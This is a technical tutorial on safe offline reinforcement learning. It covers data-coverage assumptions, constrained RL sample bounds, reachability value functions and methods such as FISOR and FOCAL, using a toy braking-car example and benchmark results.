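*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets out the coverage assumptions that theorists commonly make. The strongest requires the behaviour policy to try every action in every reachable state, while the weakest requires it to cover only the states and actions that one optimal policy visits.

With distances up to 20 and speeds up to 7, the toy car has 504 state-action pairs, and 231 of them lead to a certain crash. A log that covers every policy would have to include all 231. For this reason, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) call this requirement impossible to meet in safe offline learning in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. By contrast, the best safe policy from (9, 3) coasts twice and brakes three times, visiting five pairs before the car stops at the wall.

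Five pairs can be enough because the learner is pessimistic, even though it isn't told in advance which five they are. Suppose it never overestimates a policy's value, and it underestimates the covered policy's value by at most e. It picks the policy with the highest estimate. That policy's true value is at least its estimate, which is at least the covered policy's estimate. The covered policy's estimate is at most e below its true value, so the chosen policy is at most e worse than the covered policy, even if the log has almost no data about the others.

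Restricting the target to safe actions changes which policy the log has to cover. In the tree from the previous section, the lower branch earns 2, and the upper branch leads to a choice between an unsafe path worth 3 and a safe path worth 1. Suppose careful operators took the upper branch and then the safe path in 80% of runs, and took the lower branch in the other 20%.

| Choice | Share of logged runs | Ratio for the best safe policy | Ratio for the unrestricted optimum |
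|---|---|---|---|
| early fork, lower branch | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| early fork, upper branch | 80% | 0 | 1.25 |
| late fork, safe path | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| late fork, unsafe path | 0% | 0 | infinite |

The unrestricted optimum has an infinite ratio, and ten times as many runs by the same operators would not change that. The ratio would become finite only if someone took the unsafe path. The best safe policy has a ratio of 5, and closure ensures that its values never depend on the missing pair. However, its ratio would also be infinite if careful operators had avoided a safe and profitable action because it was close to the boundary.

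*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that uses the ratio C to calculate how much data is enough. With S states and runs of H steps, a number of samples proportional to S · H² · C/ε² is enough to get within ε of the optimum. According to the survey, no algorithm can guarantee to beat the behaviour policy when the ratio is infinite. This is a worst-case result, and a learner can still beat the behaviour policy in the tree. The operators there average 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 1.2, and a learner can reach 2 from their log even though the unrestricted optimum has an infinite ratio.

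### Joining pieces of different runs

A log can cover a policy that no operator ever followed from start to finish. Suppose a task has three decision points, and operators chose the best action 5% of the time at each, independently. In 10,000 runs, the expected number with the best action at all three points is 10,000 · 0.05³ = 1.25, and there is a 29% chance that the log contains no such run. But if every run reaches all three points regardless of what happened earlier, the log contains about 500 examples of the best action at each point.

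Value learning can use these examples separately. It can estimate the value of the good choice at the last point from the 500 examples there, use that estimate in the targets at the second point, and use the result in the targets at the first. Imitating the best complete runs did well in some of the earlier comparisons, but here there would be about one such run to imitate.

The outcome is very different if a run reaches each decision point only after making the good choice at the one before.

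| | Good examples at points 1, 2 and 3 | Coverage ratio of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Every run reaches all three points | 500, 500, 500 | 20 |
| Only good choices lead onwards | 500, 25, 1.25 | 8,000 |

The operators chose well 5% of the time in both rows. Coverage depends on how often they reached a given state as well as how often they chose an action there.

Joining pieces also relies on the state containing everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the car's brakes fade when hot, and the log doesn't record their temperature. One driver arrives at (6, 3) with cold brakes, coasts and stops in time. Another arrives there with brakes hot from a long descent. The learner treats the two arrivals as the same state, so it can join the second driver's approach to the first driver's stop, giving a route on which the car would hit the wall.

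### What the theorems need besides coverage

The results so far apply when the value function is stored as a table. When the learner uses neural networks or another family of functions, coverage alone doesn't guarantee success, so theorists add assumptions about the family. One assumption, realizability, is that the family contains the true value function. Another, Bellman completeness, is that applying the Bellman update to any member of the family produces another member. Completeness is hard to arrange because each function added to the family needs its updated version in the family too, so enlarging the family can break it.

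*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that coverage and realizability are not enough for learning from logged data, even though they suffice for ordinary supervised learning. Spreading the data evenly over the features that describe states and actions doesn't solve the problem either. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives a lower bound for this case that grows as (d/2)ᴴ, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in a run. With 10 features, (d/2)ᴴ is about 10 million for 10 steps and about 95 trillion for 20.

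*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that avoids these barriers. It learns a value function together with a weight for each state-action pair, which is the target policy's visits divided by the log's. It assumes that the learner's function families contain the right answer for both, and that the log covers one optimal policy. A penalty keeps the policy's visits close to those in the log. The data needed grows as 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best policy under the penalty, and as 1/ε⁶ to come within ε of the true optimum. Halving the error therefore takes 16 or 64 times as much data, which is a large increase but no longer an exponential one.

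An example by Zhan and colleagues shows why the penalty matters for safety. Going left from the start leads to a state that always earns 1. Going right leads to a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The log contains the step to the right but no record of what happens after it. Both directions have the same optimal value, so without the penalty the algorithm may go right even with infinite data, and then it has to guess which action earns 1.

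Zhan and colleagues also address logs that cover no optimal policy. The practitioner sets a ceiling on the ratio, and the algorithm learns a policy that performs nearly as well as the best one under that ceiling. If the log is poor, even that best policy may perform badly.

How the log was compiled can matter as much as its contents. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies a family of problems with fairly simple value structure, in which the log mixes runs from several policies. It proves that learning these problems from a polynomial number of samples is impossible if each sample comes from a separately drawn policy, and that two samples from the same policy are necessary. This is a modest argument for storing an operator or controller identifier with every transition, since it is easy to record at the time but hard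 to reconstruct later.

### Results for cost limits

Adding a cost limit made one-policy coverage harder to achieve. A standard approach alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy for reward minus a weight times cost. The second raises the weight if the current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. This requires estimating the current policy's cost, but policies partway through training may go where the log has no data.

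This is why Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, still assume that the log covers every candidate policy. They removed a different assumption, the completeness that Le, Voloshin and Yue had needed in 2019. Leaving out logarithmic terms, their bound on the number of samples is proportional to

C² / ((1 − γ)⁴ · φ² · ε²)

The margin φ comes from assuming that a strictly feasible policy exists, one whose cost stays strictly below the limit. The learned policy may exceed the limit by an amount of order ε. Training against a slightly stricter limit removes this excess without changing the 1/ε² growth. The formula is useful for seeing which factors increase the amount of data needed, but not for deciding how many runs to record, because moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the result by 10,000.

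Wei and colleagues reduced the coverage requirement to a single policy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. Their algorithm starts from a reference policy, which can be the existing controller or an imitation of the log, and learns a policy that is guaranteed to do at least as well on reward at the same level of safety, up to that error. This suits a plant whose current controller is acceptable, but if the reference policy has accidents, the learned policy may have them at the same rate.

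In both of these results, C is the root mean square of the ratio over the log, which is less strict than the maximum defined above. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time on some emergency manoeuvre, the log spends 0.01% of its time on it, and both divide the rest of their time in the same proportions. The maximum ratio is 100, but the root mean square is only about 1.4. An average is reasonable for predicting total reward, but it can be small even when the log barely covers the one pair that matters for safety, so an engineer should look at the maximum as well.

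*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) gives a computationally efficient algorithm for which the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² when the log covers one optimal policy. The method assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, which few physical systems satisfy exactly. It also extends to problems with constraints.

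Ko and colleagues assume neither linear structure nor a reference policy. Some methods learn weights first and then convert them into a policy. The conversion requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are usually unknown, so in practice these methods imitate logged actions in proportion to their weights. Ko and colleagues construct a two-state example where this imitation picks the worse of two policies at least a quarter of the time, however large the log. Their own algorithm avoids the conversion by optimising the policy directly, and its error shrinks as C/√n for n samples. It assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that an upper bound on C is known, and that the chosen family of functions contains the value function of every candidate policy. The policy it returns is near-optimal but may slightly exceed the limit.

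Their method was the only one of the eight tested that kept its average cost within the limit on all eight simulated tasks. Its average reward was 0.30 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.52 for imitating only the low-cost runs, and its reward was close to zero or negative on three of the tasks. A policy can satisfy a cost limit by hardly moving, and the near-optimal reward predicted by the theory evidently wasn't achieved on those tasks.

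Better algorithms won't remove the dependence on coverage. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves a lower bound, proportional to the coverage ratio, for methods that achieve zero violation of a cost limit. It also proves that zero violation requires a strictly feasible policy.

### Why this does not settle hard constraints

All of these constrained results limit expected total cost, so they don't carry over to a rule that must hold at every step. Setting the limit to zero doesn't help, because the proofs need a policy whose cost is below the limit by a margin φ, and no policy's cost can be below zero. Raising the limit slightly restores a margin but permits some crashes. A small margin also increases the bound of Hong and colleagues, which grows by a factor of 10,000 when φ falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

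*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to a hard constraint. It proves that if an algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the log satisfies a condition relating it to the rewards, the learned policy has only a small probability of ever leaving the states that the behaviour policy can reach. If none of those states are unsafe, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state has the same upper bound. This doesn't guarantee that every step is safe, but it limits the risk over a whole run rather than the average cost.

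For methods that estimate the feasible region from a log, the evidence on data requirements comes mostly from experiments. Zheng and colleagues warn that a small log could hurt FISOR's performance. Keswani and colleagues later tested this by training FISOR and their own method on half and a quarter of the runs. They report normalised cost, which is the average episode cost divided by the limit, so any value up to 1 is within the limit. On a task with a simulated four-legged runner, FISOR's cost rose from 0.03 on the full log to 0.22 on half and 0.67 on a quarter. Their own method's cost rose from 0 on the full log to 0.53 on a quarter in a drone task. Every result stayed within the limit, but a cost of 0.67 would still violate a hard constraint.

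### Which unsafe actions matter

A learner only needs to know about the unsafe actions it might otherwise choose. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, make this precise for systems without randomness. They start with a set of permitted state-action pairs, which may contain mistakes, and a controller that takes the permitted action it ranks highest. In a feasible state, an unsafe action is critical if the controller ranks it at least as high as every safe action.

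They prove that, when the permitted set includes the best safe actions, the controller behaves exactly as it would with perfect knowledge if and only if the set excludes every critical pair. Wrongly permitting other unsafe actions doesn't change its behavior, because the controller chooses an action before reaching them on its list.

Accelerating at (6, 3) is critical if the learner values it at 5.88, above the 5.61 for coasting, but not if it has learned the true value, −5. The set of critical pairs therefore changes as Q changes during training. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this for changing policies, but leave open how it affects the amount of data needed.

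Their experiment used a simulated hovercraft with one state variable. After 196 samples, the learned set of permitted pairs was 43% smaller than the true one, yet the controller's actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average. But the learner found the critical pairs by trying them, and it failed four times in 20 episodes. With a fixed log, the alternative is to train a first version of the policy, list the actions it prefers that are missing from the log, and show the list to an engineer. The list will have far fewer entries than the 231 fatal pairs in the toy car, but it has to be redone after each round of training.

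Having less data near the boundary doesn't always make a policy unsafe. Keswani and colleagues trained their method on only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost in three locomotion tasks, and none of the resulting policies incurred any cost. One simulated robot's reward held at 0.94, but the one-legged hopper's fell to 0.27, compared with 0.83 in a test with the full log. The selected runs still averaged 10 to 19 units of cost per episode, so the training data included many violations.

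### Auditing a log

An engineer can't use any of the theorems to certify that a particular log has enough coverage, because the coverage ratio depends on an optimal policy that is still unknown. The engineer can still check the log for gaps that would make the ratio large, first before training and again once there is a policy to compare with the log.

The first step is to count how often each action occurs in each kind of state. Continuous variables need grouping, and the groups should reflect the hazard. For a car, the distance left over after braking is more useful than the position on the road. It is better to count separate runs than rows, because the proofs above assume independent samples and fifty consecutive rows from one run are nearly identical. After training, the engineer can divide the policy's probability for each action by the share of the time operators chose it in the same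 kind of state. As the three decision points showed, a ratio of 20 at each may mean an overall ratio of 20 or of 8,000, so the counts of states need checking as well.

Thin coverage often shows up in training as disagreement between networks that start from different random weights. Their values are similar for well-covered state-action pairs and scattered for the rest. Some values may also be impossible. From (6, 3), no car can earn more than 6 without hitting the wall, so any higher estimate is wrong, but this check would miss the fatal estimate of 5.88. In testing, the typical sign of thin coverage is that the policy earns much less than its Q-values predicted.

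**Safe alternatives.** For each state that the policy may reach, the log should contain at least one safe action and its result. With only one, the learner can imitate it but has no other safe action to compare it with. A check should find the states that logged runs enter but never leave, like the state on the right in the example by Zhan and colleagues. The target for entering such a state uses a value that no record supports, and this value will change noticeably between training runs. During a test, the policy's actions there may look arbitrary. At (3, 3), braking is the only safe action, so a log without an example of braking there gives the learner no safe action to learn from.

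Many logs mark the end of a run with a single flag, although runs can end because of a violation, a finished task, a time limit, or a person taking over. The future value is zero after a finished task, but after a time limit the target must still include the estimated value of the next state. If the recording of the doomed car from (20, 7) stops one step before the crash and the program sets the future value to zero, the learner assigns this run 17.24 points instead of 11.33. This error appears in training as low estimated risk at the end of runs that timed out, and in testing as violations just after the length at which the logged runs stopped. Tests should therefore run for longer than the logged runs.

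Two checks by Keswani and colleagues suggest how such errors appear in a trained model. Their method learns a hazard value for each state and each action, and a state should be no more hazardous than its safest logged action. On one task, they counted the transitions where the model classified the state as unrecoverable but the logged action as safe. These contradictions stayed below 5% of the data, and leaving them out of training made little difference. The second check compared the hazard values with later outcomes in test runs. On three tasks, the model had classified the action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. Later actions may have caused some of these violations, but consistency between the estimates clearly does not prove that they are correct.

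### Overrides that nobody recorded

The gaps above come from missing records. A human override can leave records that are complete, plentiful and wrong.

Suppose an automatic controller drives the toy car while a safety driver can pull a powerful handbrake. At (6, 3) the controller accelerates, and the car moves to (2, 4), where its own brakes cannot prevent a crash. The driver pulls the handbrake, and the car rolls the last two units and stops just short of damage. The log records the controller's commands and the rewards, 4 and then 2, but not the use of the handbrake. Accelerating therefore appears to be worth 4 + 0.9 · 2 = 5.80, more than the 5.61 for coasting. A learner that infers safety from outcomes will also label the action safe, because no crash followed. The learned policy will then accelerate at (6, 3) and, without the safety driver, crash every time.

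A more reliable safety driver makes this worse, because the log contains fewer crashes. If a share p of the rescues fails, the average value of accelerating is 5.80 − 10.80 · p. This stays above 5.61 as long as p is below about 1.8%, so the learner avoids accelerating only if the driver fails more often than that.

Counting pairs doesn't reveal the problem, and pessimism about rare actions doesn't help, because the log has many examples of accelerating and the coverage ratio looks acceptable. Every theorem in this section assumes that an action leads to the same next states in the log as it will in use, and these records violate that assumption. Storing the executed action at (6, 3) isn't enough either. That worked for the interlock because it replaced the command immediately, but here the car did accelerate, and the rescue came one step later.

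The best remedy is to record who was in control at every step and to store the handbrake as a separate action. The safe target can then leave the handbrake out of its maximum, because the policy won't have one. In-sample methods estimate a state's value from its logged actions, so they need the rescue transitions removed. They also need the takeover marked as a possible hazard, because a run that just stops there would look like one that ended safely.

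Engineers can check an old log against physics. The car's own brakes reduce its speed by 1 per step, so a drop from 4 to 0 in one step must have another cause. On a real machine, they can compare commands with measured actuator positions, or look for transitions that a simple model predicts badly, especially close to hazards. Shift notes and conversations with the operators may reveal the rest. The problem is hard to notice during training, because regular rescues are easy to predict and the fitting error falls as usual. It can also go unnoticed in testing. If the same safety driver sits in the car, the driver rescues the policy again when it accelerates. The test then records no crashes, and the policy appears safe unless the testers score every takeover as a failure.

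## Finding the safe actions in a log that contains violations

When nobody can write a formula for which actions are safe, a learner can use recorded crashes instead. It can trace the danger back from each crash until it reaches a state with an action that leads somewhere safer. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, expresses this process as a value function, which the learner can fit to a log in much the same way as a value function for reward.

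### The worst point on the best path

Let h(s) be positive if state s breaks the safety rule and zero or negative otherwise. A run is safe exactly when its maximum h is at most 0. The reachability value V_h(s) is the lowest maximum h that any policy can achieve starting from s, and Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. A state is feasible when V_h(s) ≤ 0, and its safe action set contains the actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0.

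For the car, let h be −1 before a crash and +1 after it. At (6, 3), Q_h is −1 for braking and coasting and +1 for accelerating. These values satisfy a recursion:

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)}

An action is as bad as the current state or the best continuation, whichever is worse. The true value function satisfies this recursion, but so does a function that equals +1 everywhere, because the larger of −1 and +1 is +1. The learner can't move away from this second solution. For example, if a car is standing still at (5, 0) and the driver keeps braking, the next state is (5, 0) again, so the recursion only requires the estimate for that state to equal itself.

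Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem by adding a discount. The target becomes

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)}

The value x of the standing car must now satisfy x = −(1 − γ) + γx, whose only solution is x = −1. The earlier contraction argument also applies, because taking a maximum with the same h(s) cannot widen the gap between two value functions. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, prove this for a version in which the disturbance is always the worst one for the driver.

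### How many steps of warning the discount allows

Rao and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that a run continues after each step. The discounted value is then the expected worst h of a run that may stop after any step. Suppose a car will crash in n steps even when driven to delay the crash as long as possible. The run reaches the crash with probability γⁿ and scores +1; otherwise it stops earlier and scores −1. The value is therefore 2γⁿ − 1.

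| State | Steps to the crash under full braking | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | no crash | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| (20, 7) | 6 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| (27, 8) | 7 | −0.04 | 0.86 |

The value is positive only if γⁿ is above one half, which gives at most 6 steps of warning at γ = 0.9 and at most 68 at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, a policy can steer into (27, 8) because that state passes the test, but one step later it reaches (20, 7), where the value turns positive and no action helps. Even 68 steps may be too few for a controller that makes a hundred decisions per second, since they last about two thirds of a second.

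Discounting never raises a state's value, so if the values are exact, the test never rejects a safe state, but it can accept an unrecoverable one.

The choice of h also affects how many steps of warning a positive value provides before a violation. In their benchmark tests, Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones because the logs record only whether a violation occurred. The value n steps before a violation is then 26γⁿ − 1, which is positive for n up to 324 at γ = 0.99.

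A graded h can have the opposite effect. If h is minus the distance to the wall and +1 after a crash, every distant state adds a large negative number to the average. At γ = 0.99, the warning for a car under full braking shrinks from 68 steps to 7, and the doomed state (35, 9) gets a value of −0.18. An engineer with a distance sensor may well prefer a graded h, since it also measures how close a safe path comes to the hazard. In that case, h should have a lower limit slightly below zero, so that large distances don't outweigh a later crash in the average.

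### Why a sum of costs is a poor test

A more familiar approach is to assign a cost of 1 to each violation, learn the expected discounted sum of these costs, V_c, and classify a state as feasible if V_c is zero. For the toy car, V_c is γⁿ before an unavoidable crash and 0 in a safe state, so V_h = 2V_c − 1. The two values contain the same information here, and the tests differ only in their thresholds.

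A cost test at zero leaves no margin for error, just like a cost limit of zero. The sign test on V_h puts the threshold halfway between the values for a safe state and a crash, so it misclassifies a safe state only if the error exceeds 1. Zheng and colleagues compared the two tests in a simple navigation task with two hazards, where they could compute the true feasible region by simulating the safest manoeuvre from each state. Even with a tolerance of 0.001, the cost test marked far too much of the space as infeasible. The region from V_h was close to the true one.

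Raising the cost threshold to one half would reproduce the sign test for a single crash. But in many tasks a robot can stay in a hazard for several steps and incur a cost at each one. At γ = 0.9, ten consecutive steps with a cost of 1, starting 20 steps from now, add up to 0.79, while a single such step 10 steps from now counts as 0.35. The threshold would therefore flag the more distant hazard and miss the closer one. V_h depends on the worst violation and how soon it comes, so with the simple two-valued h the closer hazard always has the higher value.

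### Taking the minimum over logged actions

Like the maximum in ordinary value learning, the minimum in the target ranges over actions that nobody tried. FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids this by turning the expectile loss of IQL upside down. It fits V_h(s) to the values of the logged actions with the loss

L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an action's error nine times as heavily when the action is safer than the current estimate as when it is more dangerous. V_h therefore ends up close to the value of the safest logged action, and the program uses V_h in the target in place of the minimum.

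How close V_h gets to the safe action's value depends on how often drivers took that action. At (6, 3), with γ = 0.9 and h of ±1, coasting has a value of −1 and accelerating 0.62. If the log contains both equally often, V_h is −0.84. If 95% of the drivers accelerated, V_h is 0.10, and the state looks infeasible even though coasting is safe.

The large penalty of 25 makes this much more likely. With this penalty and γ = 0.99, accelerating has a value of 24.5, and V_h turns positive once about 27% of the drivers accelerate. A larger penalty therefore gives earlier warning but also raises more false alarms. False alarms are the safer kind of mistake, although they reduce reward.

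Zheng and colleagues found that FISOR works best when the average predicted V_h over the log is around 0, which an engineer can check without running the policy. The right penalty therefore depends on the share of logged states that are doomed. Safe states have a value of −1, so, ignoring the discount, a penalty of 25 brings the average to 0 if about 4% of the logged states are doomed. If only 1% are doomed, the penalty would have to be about 99. If the log contains no violations, no penalty would work, because every value would be −1.

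### One policy from two value functions

The learner now has a reward value and a reachability value, and has to combine them into one policy. Earlier methods added the two with an adjustable weight, so that an error in either value, or in the policy, could disturb the other two during training. FISOR trains both values to completion first. It then imitates the logged actions with weights that depend on the state:

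- If V_h(s) ≤ 0, the weight is exp(3 · (Q_r − V_r)) for actions with Q_h ≤ 0, and zero for all other actions.
- If V_h(s) > 0, the weight is exp(−5 · (Q_h − V_h)), and reward plays no part.

Q_r and V_r are the reward values, which FISOR learns with unmodified IQL. Suppose the log at (6, 3) contains braking, coasting and accelerating equally often. Accelerating gets a weight of zero. Coasting is worth 0.27 more than braking, so its weight is e^0.81 ≈ 2.25 times as large. The resulting policy coasts 69% of the time and brakes 31%. At (2, 3) the crash is unavoidable, and the weights favour braking because it delays the crash by a step.

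A simple network that outputs an average action with some spread around it would represent such a policy badly. If half the logged drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action would steer into the obstacle. FISOR instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce an action. Zheng and colleagues prove that multiplying each logged action's training error by its weight is enough to make the trained model sample from the weighted policy. At each time step, FISOR draws 16 actions from the model and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

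One weakness of this design is that the reward values ignore the safety rule, so FISOR can choose the upper branch in the earlier tree example. A natural fix could be to fit V_r only to logged actions with Q_h ≤ 0, which would turn IQL's target into an in-sample version of the safe target. An older method, CPQ (2022), did something similar with a learned cost value and treated untried actions as unsafe. It earned almost no reward on most tasks in tests by Zheng and colleagues, so the fix is probably only as good as the estimate of the safe set.

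The other weak point is the rule for infeasible states. Once a state is unsafe, the two-valued h gives every action there the same Q_h of 25, because h is already at its maximum. The exact weights are then all equal, so the robot imitates the log when it should take the quickest way out. A graded h helps only partly, by giving a higher Q_h to actions that lead deeper into the hazard.

### FISOR's results in 2024

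Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of logs for safe offline learning. In these tasks, simulated robots must avoid hazards or obey speed limits, and simulated cars must drive in traffic. FISOR used the same settings on every task and was the only one of seven methods whose average cost always stayed within the limit. Its average reward in each of the three groups of tasks was between 0.30 and 0.39, on a scale where 1 is the best run in the log. Plain imitation averaged between 0.35 and 0.72, but its costs were three to eleven times the limit.

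These results fall short of a hard constraint, because FISOR had recorded violations on 19 of the 26 tasks. On one task in which a car pushes a box, its normalised cost was 0.89 with a limit of 10, or about nine units of cost per episode. The reason Zheng and colleagues give follows from the coverage problem. They proved that actions with Q_h ≤ 0 keep the system safe, but the proof holds only in states that the log covers, and nothing fully prevents the policy from leaving those states.

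To see which parts of the method mattered, they also replaced the reachability value with a cost value on eight robot tasks. The average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the cost rose above the limit on two of the tasks. The simulated car on the run task went from a reward of 0.73 to −0.33 with no violations, which suggests that it had stopped doing anything useful. One drone had both a negative reward and a cost of five times the limit. These results agree with the argument about thresholds, since a misplaced boundary can make a region too small in one place and too large in another.

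In a second test, Zheng and colleagues gave every action in an infeasible state a weight of zero. The cost exceeded the limit on five of six car tasks. On one of them it reached 6.5 times the limit, compared with 0.58 times for the full method. They conclude that the policy needs recovery behaviour. That is plausible, but zero weights also remove all training data from those states, so the policy's actions there were extrapolated from other states. A comparison with plain imitation in infeasible states would have shown how much the recovery rule itself adds.

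Training the values before the policy seems to matter at least as much to FISOR's success as the choice of reachability values. Zheng and colleagues adapted an earlier online method that uses the same kind of value but trains it together with the policy, and they added a term to keep the policy close to the log. On the eight robot tasks, the adapted method's average cost was 17 times the limit, compared with 0.10 times for FISOR.

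### Better policies from the same values

Later work has mostly kept the operator and changed the steps after it. Keswani and colleagues use the same h, with values of −1 and 25, and learn both value functions as FISOR does, but they object to the exponential weights. If the learner overestimates an action's advantage by 1, the factor of 3 in the exponent makes its weight about 20 times too large. FISOR caps the weights at 100 to limit the effect of such errors, but then all actions above the cap get the same weight.

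Their method, FOCAL, starts from a logged action and moves it along the slope of the value function, in the direction that raises Q_r if the state looks feasible or lowers Q_h if it doesn't. A penalty on the distance from the logged action keeps the move small. The noise in each update then grows in proportion to the variance of the errors in the value function, and no longer exponentially. However, the new action may be slightly unsafe even when the logged one was safe. Keswani and colleagues bound how far its Q_h can rise, but the bound is above zero.

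To choose an action, FOCAL generates several candidates in a single pass through a network, discards those with Q_h > 0, and executes the one with the highest Q_r. If none are left, it executes the one with the lowest Q_h. It also generates more varied candidates in states that look far from danger than in states that look close to it.

| Group of tasks | FISOR reward | FOCAL reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL cost |
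|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Both methods stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks, two of which differ from those in the 2024 test. FOCAL got clearly more reward on the robot tasks. In the MetaDrive traffic simulator, its cost nearly tripled with no gain in reward, so I would not call it an improvement for driving.

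FOCAL has a clearer advantage in speed. On a two-legged walking task, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR, whose diffusion model has to remove noise repeatedly for each action.

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) address the same delay in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*. They learn a reachability value from the log and train a flow model to imitate the logged behaviour. The flow model also turns noise into actions over several steps, so they train a second network to produce a safe, rewarding action in one step. Because the learned boundary contains errors, they also adjust the safety threshold on held-out data. This adjustment is valid only if the held-out cases and the later ones are interchangeable, and a new policy can break that condition by visiting different states. Rao and colleagues also object that compressing a policy into a faster one after training weakens strict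 safety guarantees.

Another option is to learn one value instead of two. *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (EpiFlow, 2026) adds a number z to the state to represent a level of performance. For each logged state, EpiFlow searches for the z at which the combined value changes sign. It uses the result to reweight the logged behaviour, so the policy never has to switch between a reward rule and a safety rule. This is appealing for cases like the tree example, because a reward that requires an unsafe path no longer counts towards the value of a safe action.

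### Correcting actions with a learned barrier

Control engineers often keep an existing controller and correct its actions only when necessary, using a barrier function B(s) that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The corrected action is the one closest to the controller's choice that keeps B from falling too quickly. B may fall while it is large but must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

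*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns such a function from a log. It uses the discounted reachability target with the sign reversed, and an expectile loss again replaces the search for the best action. But it learns only a value for each state and applies the expectile loss to the whole target. Kostrikov and colleagues avoided this shortcut in IQL, but it does no harm if the same action in a given state always has the same result.

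One experiment used plain imitation as the controller in a simulated task where a ground vehicle has to avoid an obstacle. It measured the share of safe episodes over five training runs.

| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Imitation with the learned barrier | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| The same, with the true dynamics for the correction | 99.5% | 55.9 |

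The barrier reduced unsafe episodes from about one in 24 with FISOR to about one in 58. To correct an action, the program must predict how the action will change the state, which it does with a dynamics model learned from the log. The last row shows that errors in this model account for many of the remaining failures.

Tayal and colleagues also tried using the model to train the barrier, which lowered the share of safe episodes to 94.6%. They attribute the drop to extrapolation error, which returned because the model was then making predictions about actions missing from the log. They don't claim a formal safety certificate, since the barrier and the model are both approximations.

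### A feasible region from emergency manoeuvres

The most realistic log in this line of work comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had five professional drivers carry out more than 300 collision-avoidance runs in a production car, with an obstacle ahead on a straight road. The team mirrored and shifted the recordings to obtain about 4.4 million transitions, of which about 35% came from trajectories with collisions. They computed h from the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability, so a skid counts as a violation even if the car misses the obstacle. Computing h also means that an engineer could turn a clean run into a collision by shifting the obstacle's recorded position, without anyone having to crash a car.

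They learned V_h with the discounted operator and the reversed expectile loss, giving extra weight to states with values near zero so that the network would fit the boundary closely. As physics suggests, the learned zone of unrecoverable states grows when speed rises from 10 to 15 metres per second, mainly along the road in front of the obstacle, where a faster car needs more room.

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator rather than from the log, using V_h as a cost. In ten simulated runs, the car always avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane. When the cost was h, which covers only the present moment, the car still never hit the obstacle but completed the manoeuvre in only seven runs. A car that reacts only when it is about to skid can avoid the obstacle and still fail to recover afterwards.

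The team then tested the policy against a conventional planner in the real car, on a slippery surface at about 15 metres per second. With the policy, the car's sideways speed peaked at 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 with the planner, and its largest steering angle was 5 degrees, compared with 11. This single comparison shows that a region learned from logged emergencies can be useful on a real road, but not how often it would fail.

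### Safety as a yes-or-no value

The discount makes the answer unique but also limits the warning. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop it and accept that there will be several answers. Their safety value b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after the action and 0 if it is not. It satisfies

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

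where i(s) is 1 in unsafe states. For systems without randomness, they prove that every solution describes a region in which the system can stay safe forever, apart from one useless solution that marks everything as unsafe. They also prove that no state outside the region can get into it.

The toy car has many such solutions. One is the true feasible region. The others are smaller regions, containing only the states from which the car can stop at least one unit from the wall, or two units, and so on. Each smaller region treats the wall as closer than it is. It is still a solution because a car that is too close to stop before the imagined wall can't move backwards into the region. The useless solution is the extreme case, where the imagined wall is so close that no car can stop in time. None of these solutions accepts a state from which the car can't avoid hitting the real wall, whereas the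 discounted value can.

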